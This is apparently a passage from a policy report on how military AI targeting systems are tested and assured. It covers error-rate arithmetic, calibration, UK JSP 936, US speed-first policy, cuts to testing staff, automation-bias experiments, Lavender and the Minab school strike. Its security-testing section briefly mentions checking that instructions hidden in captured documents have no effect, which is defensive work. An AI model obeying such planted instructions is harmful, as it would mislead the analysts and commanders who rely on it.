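*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that military AI be assured by making explicit claims about a system and gathering evidence for each, from the origin of the training data to security reports. A claim must be specific enough to test, and "identifies vehicles accurately" is too vague. For the yard, a testable claim might be that in daytime satellite pictures of this coast, the system labels a civilian lorry as a missile carrier less than once in 1,000 times.

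Each type of error needs its own limit on how often it may occur, because the consequences differ. If the system mistakes food lorries for missile carriers, the lorry drivers may die. The opposite mistake may send a convoy past a loaded launcher. If the system gives no answer, an analyst loses ten minutes. The headquarters should set these limits before it sees any results, because afterwards it may be tempted to accept whatever the system scored.

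The claim also has to specify the conditions it covers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which testers have shown acceptable performance. It requires teams to test at the edges of this domain and show that the system behaves safely outside it. If the domain is clear daylight, for example, the safe response to a foggy picture might be to give no answer.

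Most published results for military language models, including SALUTE's and WARBENCH's, come from testing a model on its own. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Their main weakness is that developers can unintentionally tune a model to the test. Suppose they train 40 versions, each right 90 percent of the time, and try them all on 500 questions. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the best one will score about 93 percent by luck.

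JSP 936 guards against this by requiring three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when it is good enough. A separate team keeps the third and uses it to verify the finished model. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has a new platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. A headquarters can get a similar benefit by withholding a few hundred of its own solved cases from every supplier.

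Prepared cases, like the reformatted briefing material in the US Air Force's third planning experiment, are tidier than real work, where reports arrive late, arrive twice or use a village's old name. Testers can replay a past week of message traffic at its original speed, cut the link for an hour, withdraw a report halfway through, and check that the system's answers change when they should. If the test environment differs from the operational one, JSP 936 requires the team to analyse the differences and deal with them.

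A test with users has to measure how accurate the staff and the system are together, because nobody can work this out from their separate scores. If the staff alone are right 90 percent of the time and the system alone 95 percent, together they might reach 97 percent because the staff catch some of the system's mistakes, or only 93 percent because they overrule some of its correct answers. The test should also give staff the same time limit they will have in real use, since a trial that allows five minutes per recommendation is poor evidence of how they will perform in a campaign that allows 14 seconds. Staff know when they are in a trial, and they are probably more alert then than in the fourth month of a war.

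In a parallel run, the staff work as before while the system produces recommendations that nobody acts on. Suppose the two disagree about 30 of 300 sites, and an investigation finds that the staff were wrong about 12 and the system about 18. This counts against the system, but investigators should also check a random sample of the 270 sites where the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake by relying on the same old record. JSP 936 allows a team to argue that an AI system is acceptable because it is no riskier than the people or software it replaces, and a parallel run is the most direct way to check that argument.

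Once the system is in use, a headquarters seldom finds out what was in a yard it dismissed, although it may find out what was in one it raided. Monitoring therefore has to include a random sample of all recommendations, including those that led to no action. JSP 936 makes monitoring compulsory and recommends extra expert checks where AI supports important or risky decisions. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

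### Calibration

People can work with a system that is sometimes wrong if its stated confidence tells them when to check. To test calibration, testers group past answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. These figures, for 400 answers about vehicles, are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 80% | 100 | 74 | 74% |
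| 60% | 100 | 61 | 61% |

The system is well calibrated when it reports 60 percent confidence but overconfident when it reports 95 percent. At that level, users would expect 10 wrong answers in 200, but there were 30. Overconfidence is most harmful at 95 percent because a busy officer is most likely to accept these answers without checking. The gap at 80 percent could be due to chance, since with only 100 answers the true accuracy might be anywhere from about 65 to 82 percent.

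Good calibration is not enough by itself. A system that reported 76 percent confidence in each of the 400 answers would be almost perfectly calibrated, because 305 were right, but nobody could use that figure to decide which answers to check.

If tests show that a model is right 85 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence, software can display 85 percent instead. This correction works only for cases like those in the test, so when the system moves from open country to a city, testers have to count again how often the model is right. They can use the same method to check whether a language model uses words such as "likely" as the US intelligence scale defines them.

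### The arithmetic of rare errors

Some mistakes do so much harm that even a low error rate is too high, and it takes a large test to support a low rate. If a system's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, then

chance of no errors in *n* cases = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system with a 1 percent error rate would get through 300 cases without an error only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Testers who see no errors in 300 representative cases can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases, so showing a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If testers see one error, they need 473 cases in total to support the 1 percent limit.

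A system that makes 1,000 recommendations a day would make ten errors a day at an error rate of 1 percent, and one at 0.1 percent. To support a claim that the system makes at most one error every ten days, testers would need 30,000 cases without a failure. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to establish the right answer in each case, the full set would take 7,500 hours, or more than four years of work.

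The overall figure can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If only 20 of the 300 cases are hospitals, a perfect record on those 20 is compatible with an error rate for hospitals of up to about 14 percent. The cases may not be independent either. If the 300 pictures come from 30 flights, pictures from the same flight share the same weather and camera. If the system tends to get pictures from the same flight right or wrong together, the effective number of cases is closer to 30 than 300, and the upper limit on the overall error rate rises towards 10 percent.

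Another reason real work is usually harder than the test is that testers need to know the right answers. They therefore leave out sites that analysts could not identify, which are the ones a headquarters most wants help with.

A limit from testing also holds only if future cases resemble the test cases, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. Suppose the system fails only on lorries under one kind of netting, which covered 1 lorry in 1,000 in the test. The testers would report an error rate of about 0.1 percent. If the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the same netting on half its lorries, the error rate will rise to about 50 percent. A low error rate in testing is therefore weaker evidence of how the system will perform once the enemy has had time to observe it and adapt.

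### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested. When users of Maven moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok in 2026, earlier tests of Maven's language functions no longer applied to the system they were using. Smaller changes can matter too. In the WARBENCH tests, compressing a small model to save memory made its plans break the law of armed conflict more often.

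An update can raise the average score and still introduce new mistakes. Suppose the old model answers 920 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The new one fixes 50 of its mistakes but gets 30 of the other questions wrong, so it scores 940. Those 30 errors are on questions where headquarters staff had learned to trust the system. Testers should run both versions on the same cases and read every answer that changed from right to wrong. JSP 936 requires testing both existing and new behaviour after an update, partly to detect catastrophic forgetting.

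Some changes call for the whole sequence and others for only part of it:

| Change | What may go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Anything | The whole sequence, starting with the old test cases |
| New prompt | Format, refusals, readiness to agree with the user | The model alone, then a sample with real data, and with users if the answers read differently |
| New or corrected documents | Missed passages, leaks between clearances, outdated answers | Searches and access rules, with questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should not |
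| New sensor or region | Recognition and calibration | The model alone on newly labelled pictures, then a parallel run |
| New screen or shorter time limit | What people notice | The test with users |

Documents may arrive every hour, so nobody can repeat the search tests by hand each time. Software can instead run a few hundred fixed questions through the system every night and alert someone when the answers change.

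A buyer can retest a system after a change only if it knows about the change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), known as Memorandum 11, requires US agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Published scores go out of date in the same way. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Suppliers have since replaced those models, so a buyer should not use the scores to judge a current one. Kane and Chaudhry's broader point, that a model's reliability varies greatly from task to task, still holds.

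### Security testing

Security testers try to make a system fail or reveal secrets. JSP 936 requires teams to consider ordinary break-ins as well as attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or presenting a misleading input. For the system at the warehouse yard, testers would also check that analysts never receive reports above their clearance, that instructions hidden in a captured document have no effect, and that the system fails safely when it loses its connection.

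A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is hard to interpret. The calculation with 300 cases does not apply here, because attackers choose their attempts and learn from each one. If two testers fail to break in during a week, that is only weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail in a year. A careful buyer therefore also limits the damage a successful attacker could do, for example by not letting the system change target records by itself.

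People who did not build the system should test it, and they need to test it again after each major update. Under Memorandum 11, the government's partnerships with AI companies may include joint exercises of this kind.

### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026) argues for speed in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's AI office must arrange for forces to be able to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a model. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement set by the Pentagon's own rules rather than by law.

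The strategy is ambiguous about testing. In it, Hegseth orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, testing, contracting and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He could mean obstacles to testing, but the word "other" suggests that testing is itself one of the policies that slow fielding. His speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, is just as ambiguous. Either way, the board can waive a test that only Pentagon policy requires. The strategy also requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but it does not mention error rates.

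There is a good argument for moving quickly. Suppose the current model is wrong 8 percent of the time and its replacement 4 percent. At 1,000 recommendations a day, each day of delay means 40 avoidable errors, or 1,200 over a month of testing. These errors are easy to overlook because they come from a familiar system. Field use also uncovers problems that test designers missed, and by the end of a year-long test the supplier may have replaced the model. Still, the headquarters has to test the new model on its own work to find out whether it is better.

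Thirty days is enough for a good deal of testing if everything is ready on the day of release, but not if the unit first has to collect the test cases. Ten analysts spending 15 minutes on each answer could check 3,000 in about two working weeks, which would leave time for a short parallel run. The rule also allows the same thirty days however much harm a model could do, which is generous for a model that drafts leave forms but short for one that describes targets.

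Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives testing more weight. Assurance, which includes rigorous testing, is one of its four "pillars", alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Trump gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. They are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if there is money for it.

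The January strategy requires the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry attribute this deadline to Memorandum 11, which asks for the most advanced models "without delay" but sets no number of days. Trump told officials to write test methods, but somebody also has to run the tests. Kane and Chaudhry are more convincing when they object that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance work and directs no funding to it.

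### Fewer testers

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but they say the Pentagon has not built the capacity to test what it now adopts so quickly. They write that when it went from one AI supplier to eight on its most secret networks, it did not expand its evaluation equipment, staff or legal advice to match. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They argue that rushed testing defeats the purpose of speed, because if nobody has found out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it.

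The best-documented shortage is in the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of those posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025, and that the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. That is nearly four programmes per post, up from about two.

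GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For about two months, they also had trouble accessing test data because work stopped on a support contract.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech he described his wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense when the main danger to troops is waiting for equipment. But if a new weapon has a fault that nobody looked for, the troops who use it in an operation bear the risk.

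The audit is only indirect evidence about AI, because it covered weapons in general and identified a risk without finding that a faulty weapon had reached troops. However, the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which dealt with emerging technologies among other things. The office also oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new capabilities.

Another audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* from October 2026, dealt with AI directly and found that the department had reported 378 AI uses by February. At that time the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The armed services and agencies do much of the work of testing themselves, but three people were few to guide everyone doing it. In November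 a source told Vincent that several senior roles in the renamed AI office were vacant.

Better testing need not take longer. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers early in programmes and test in repeated rounds, with continuing input from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The lawmakers also complained that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the disappearance as well.

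### Britain's JSP 936

Britain has made much of the test sequence compulsory for every defence project that includes AI. Its rulebook, JSP 936, also bars the ministry from adopting an AI system that is so unpredictable or so hard to check that the risk is too great for its intended use. The American strategy from January has no equivalent rule. The comparison is a little unfair, because the American document is not a rulebook, and the Pentagon has had detailed guidance on responsible AI, with 64 lines of effort, since 2022.

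British practice also lags behind the rules. The cover note of JSP 936 describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to do so. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying each requirement. There has been some progress. According to UK Defence Journal, each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a new official handbook on how to design AI systems and gather the evidence for them.

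Teams must document the provenance of all the data used to train and test an AI system. This looks almost impossible with a general language model, because the makers of GPT and Claude are unlikely to hand over a full record of their training text. Under JSP 936, however, a supplier that builds on third-party software can argue that using it has not undermined confidence in the result, and the ministry's own teams can do extra work where the evidence falls short. For a commercial model, this extra work would mostly mean testing how it behaves.

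JSP 936 sets no error rates. Teams must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and keep it "within an acceptable level". This is reasonable in a directive that covers office software as well as weapons, but a project could claim to comply after 300 test cases or after 30,000. When a system passes from development to operational use, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. If the system will make 1,000 recommendations a day, that officer should know before accepting the risk whether the tests support a limit of ten errors a day or one.

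## Keeping human review effective

When an officer approves a target on the screen, software records the officer's name and the time. This formal approval is easy to require and prove. Review is effective only if the officer would probably have noticed a serious mistake and could have stopped the attack because of it. A headquarters can collect thousands of approvals without any effective review, and its records would look the same as if every review had been effective.

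American policy mostly covers formal approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, an operator can comply by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. A House defence bill would extend it to planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, but an officer who only skims the record could still comply.

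### What a reviewer needs

A headquarters can treat each thing a reviewer needs as a design requirement and decide beforehand what would show that it is missing.

| Condition | Design requirement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to read the evidence, and a limit on the queue | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the record |
| Independent information | At least one source that the recommendation did not rely on | Reviewers open only the system's summary |
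| Competence | Training on the system's known errors, and regular practice without it | Reviewers approve test records with planted mistakes |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the attack until a named senior officer overrules it | Refused targets return unchanged and another reviewer approves them |
| No penalty for refusing | Commanders judge reviewers on accuracy, not on the number of approvals | Refusals fall to near zero, or drop after someone criticises a reviewer |

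In the warehouse case, a reviewer who reads "missile carriers, high confidence" and then the system's own summary has read the same claim twice. Independent information would be the original picture, the driver's own words or a call to someone who has watched the yard. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The rule is sensible but may be hard to apply. An old database could count as a non-AI source, but checking a target against it adds nothing if the model also drew on it.

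A single approval can also cover several judgements. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) distinguishes between the choice of target, the choice of force and the weight given to likely civilian harm. An officer may confirm that the lorries carry missiles without checking whether anyone sleeps in the warehouse. Presenting each judgement as a separate question on the screen, with its own evidence, would make it harder to skip one.

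Reviewers can lose their skills if they never do the work by hand. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

Reviewers can be penalised informally for refusing a strike. If a reviewer refuses a strike on a launcher and the launcher fires on friendly troops that evening, everyone in the headquarters will know by morning. A mistaken approval, such as a strike on a house with a family inside, may take months to emerge, if it ever does. Unless commanders correct for this, reviewers who want to protect their careers will tend to approve strikes.

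### Minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers on duty at every hour of the day. Together they have 28,800 minutes of review time a day (20 × 24 × 60). If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can complete 960 checks a day.

| Targets per day | Minutes for each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers on duty for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 | about 21 |
| 2,500 | 11.5 | about 52 |
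| 5,000 | 5.8 | about 104 |

Keeping 104 people on duty at all times takes 208 people on 12-hour shifts, or 312 on eight-hour shifts, before anyone has a day off. Even then, 104 reviewers are enough only if nobody takes a break and targets arrive evenly. If half of the 5,000 targets arrived within six hours, the headquarters would need 208 reviewers on duty during those hours.

Some targets need less than the full check. Suppose analysts examined 4,000 of the 5,000 before the war, and each of these needs only a five-minute update. About 35 reviewers on duty would then be enough, but only if the earlier work is still right. An outdated record, like the one behind the strike on the school in Minab, would get only a five-minute review.

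When recommendations arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the headquarters has to add reviewers, hold targets back or shorten the checks. Checks get shorter by default because nobody has to decide to shorten them. A limit in the software, such as 48 targets per reviewer per day, would force a commander to choose. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials suggest people may have been unable to keep up in Iran, where US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

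ARI proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack it authorises. In that time, a person reading 240 words a minute would read 20 words. The rule might give an operator a chance to stop an automated engagement, but five seconds is far too short to review a target record. At the same speed, a record with 1,200 words of evidence takes five minutes to read, so an approval after 40 seconds means the officer read at most about 160 words. A long delay is weaker evidence of how much the officer read, because they may have spent the time on something else.

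### What a refusal rate can reveal

An approval rate cannot by itself show whether reviewers are still checking, but a headquarters can find out by having other analysts carefully re-examine a random sample of the recommendations. Suppose they find that 5 percent are wrong, which would be 250 out of 5,000. If reviewers refuse only 25 of the 5,000, then even if every refusal is correct, they catch no more than a tenth of the errors:

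share of errors caught ≤ refusal rate ÷ error rate = 0.5% ÷ 5% = 10%

At least 225 wrong targets therefore get through. A refusal rate near zero is acceptable only if the error rate is also near zero, and showing that takes thousands of test cases. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that review is working either, since reviewers may be refusing correct targets.

Planting mistakes tests reviewers more directly. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. A headquarters could add known faulty records to a copy of the queue and count how many its reviewers approve. Using the live queue would be more realistic but more dangerous, because a software fault could turn a test record into a real target. Either way, the test should run at wartime speed. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that a model with acceptable benchmark results may behave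 very differently when people have to judge thousands of outputs in seconds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Formal human control failed in this way long before language models. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and identification systems made mistakes, and the units' established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

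The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew were trained soldiers doing their own job, but a British inquiry reported in 2004 that they had about a minute to decide and that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they could not check the classification against the wider air picture. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use Army and Navy air-defence incidents as a case study and conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

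### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, each did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as having "undergone extensive testing" or as still in testing.

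People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A moderate background may therefore make people more willing to defer than a minimal one, though the differences are modest. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

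Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses little by following advice, so the study is better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm deferring does.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and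 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

This is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training made the difference. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and people who can do a task themselves have less reason to defer. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took the test three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

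Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this count seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. Only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds can have contained correct advice, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that they turned it down almost nine times in ten. Yet given how well they did in practice, the advice must often have matched the answer they had already chosen. The figure therefore probably does not show that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice.

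The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In a real headquarters it would be, if the description were true. In the experiment, however, the label was assigned at random, so it was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer who hears that a system is "extensively tested" needs to ask what the tests covered.

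Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were students who looked at aircraft shapes in a survey that took about 12 minutes. No published experiment seems to have tested serving analysts as they review target records over weeks of routine work. The West Point study also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to look for a launcher because the detector did not flag it.

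### Which remedies help

A 2025 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs make people think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This fits the earlier finding in favour of showing sources instead of explanations. For the yard, a link to the original picture is probably more useful than a paragraph on why the system classified the lorries as carrying missiles.

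Neither experiment showed participants a numerical confidence score, so neither shows whether even a well-calibrated score would help reviewers decide which cases to check.

The evidence that training reduces errors is indirect. The cadets had more education in AI than the public and made fewer errors, but they had not been randomly assigned to receive it. The nine-country results also suggest that very short courses might teach people who know nothing about AI just enough to defer to it. Practice with the system's actual mistakes is probably more useful than a general lecture about AI.

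With delayed display, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. Everyone in both experiments answered before receiving advice, so the results cannot show how much the delay helped. Delayed display is also harder to arrange in a target queue, because a record's presence there already reveals the recommendation. To hide it, the headquarters would have to mix in sites that the system had rejected, and reviewing those would also take time.

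Better models may also make reviewers less careful. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch 60 percent of its mistakes, so 2 percent of its recommendations are uncaught errors. A new version is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of its mistakes. Uncaught errors then fall to 1.6 percent of recommendations, rather than the 0.8 percent they would have reached if reviewers had stayed as careful as before. Planted mistakes may help with this too, because reviewers who regularly come across errors have a reason to keep looking.

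### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of failed review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the army knew from a sample that about one identification in ten was wrong.

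If these figures are right, the list included about 3,700 people whom Lavender had wrongly identified, though it is unclear how many of them Israeli forces attacked. The content of the check is as troubling as its length, because confirming that a target is a man does not show that he is a militant. Reviewers could have done this check perfectly and still approved most of the wrong identifications. A longer check was possible, since the hypothetical team of 20 could have spent 30 minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 39 days.

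The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more attentive reviewers would not have solved the problem, because they would still have been applying the commanders' threshold.

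A later article in Just Security describes operators treating Lavender's outputs as though they were human decisions, and another in Responsible Statecraft describes approvals that took a few seconds. The second credits +972 and the first seems to draw on the same reporting, so the repetition does not make the claim much more likely. The military could settle how long reviews took by releasing approval logs, with names removed, that show how long each record was open and which evidence the reviewer looked at.

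### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about systems that only recommend targets as well as weapons that choose their own.

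The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's web page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. It lists nobody speaking for the Pentagon or for a company that sells these systems, so the hearing is a better source for the critics' case than for the response to it. The commission cannot pass or amend bills, but it did put the +972 article on Lavender into its record.

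One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that militaries use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders have confused the two. Reviewers who check one target at a time cannot correct this, because they might judge every record properly while nobody asks whether the list should be so long.

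### Tired people without AI

People also make fatal mistakes without AI, particularly when they are tired or frightened. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. More trust in the ship's combat system would have saved lives in this case. Kahn and colleagues write that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

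Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* notes that supporters also argue AI can reduce the mental burden on staff. These are serious arguments. The fair comparison is between AI and the person who would otherwise do the work, who may be a captain at the end of a night shift rather than a careful, rested analyst with plenty of time.

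Fewer errors per target can still mean more errors per day if staff approve more targets. Suppose staff without AI approve 100 targets a day and get 5 percent wrong, which makes five mistakes. With AI they approve 1,000 and get 2 percent wrong, which makes 20. Supporters and critics of the system can therefore both cite accurate figures. Whether the extra mistakes are acceptable depends partly on whether the 900 additional strikes were worth carrying out.

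A controlled trial could measure how AI affects officers' error rate. Three groups of officers would review the same cases: one without AI, one with the AI's recommendation visible from the start, and one with the recommendation visible only after they had recorded their own judgement. Each group would include some officers who were rested and others who had just finished a night shift. The organisers would need to know the right answers and include AI errors about as often as they occur in real use. They would count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and measure the time taken.

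The trial would not have to be very large. Each of the six groups would have to make about 1,140 decisions for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful approvals from 4 to 2 percent of decisions. At 30 minutes per decision, the whole trial would take about 3,400 hours, or just over four weeks' work for 20 people. It would need more decisions if some officers were much better than others. Repeating the trial with the same officers after three months of daily use would show whether they still checked the system's recommendations.

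## Investigating an error after an attack: the Minab school strike

When reviewers miss a serious mistake, somebody has to work out where it came from and why nobody stopped it. On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US records apparently still listed it as a military site.

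The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Outsiders can check the first and last steps in the chain with satellite pictures and video, but they depend on anonymous officials for the rest. In the table, "reported" marks claims that unnamed officials made to journalists.

| When | Link in the chain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | The building leaves the base and becomes a school | Established |
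| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in a tool with no connection to the target database | Reported |
| Up to 2026 | The official record still classifies the building as military | Reported |
| Before the war | The building is on a US target list | Reported, but when it got there is unknown |
| Before the war | Commanders bypass warnings that the intelligence is old | Reported |
| Before the war | Maven recommends the site for the first day | Reported, but its effect on the decision is unknown |
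| Before the war | Someone gives the final approval | Unknown who, and what evidence they saw |
| 28 February | US missiles hit the school | Established, though the US government has not formally accepted it |

Several news organisations report the same links, but their anonymous sources may be the same few people.

### An old classification

Overhead images show the building's change of use. A New York Times investigation, described in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Washington Post's analysis, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), found that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

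The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the Pentagon's database of possible targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. If both were as unsure as this person about who was responsible, each could have assumed that the other was checking the entry.

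The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises Bloomberg's July reporting, which the Los Angeles Times carried. It says MARS, the automated replacement, is years behind schedule, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

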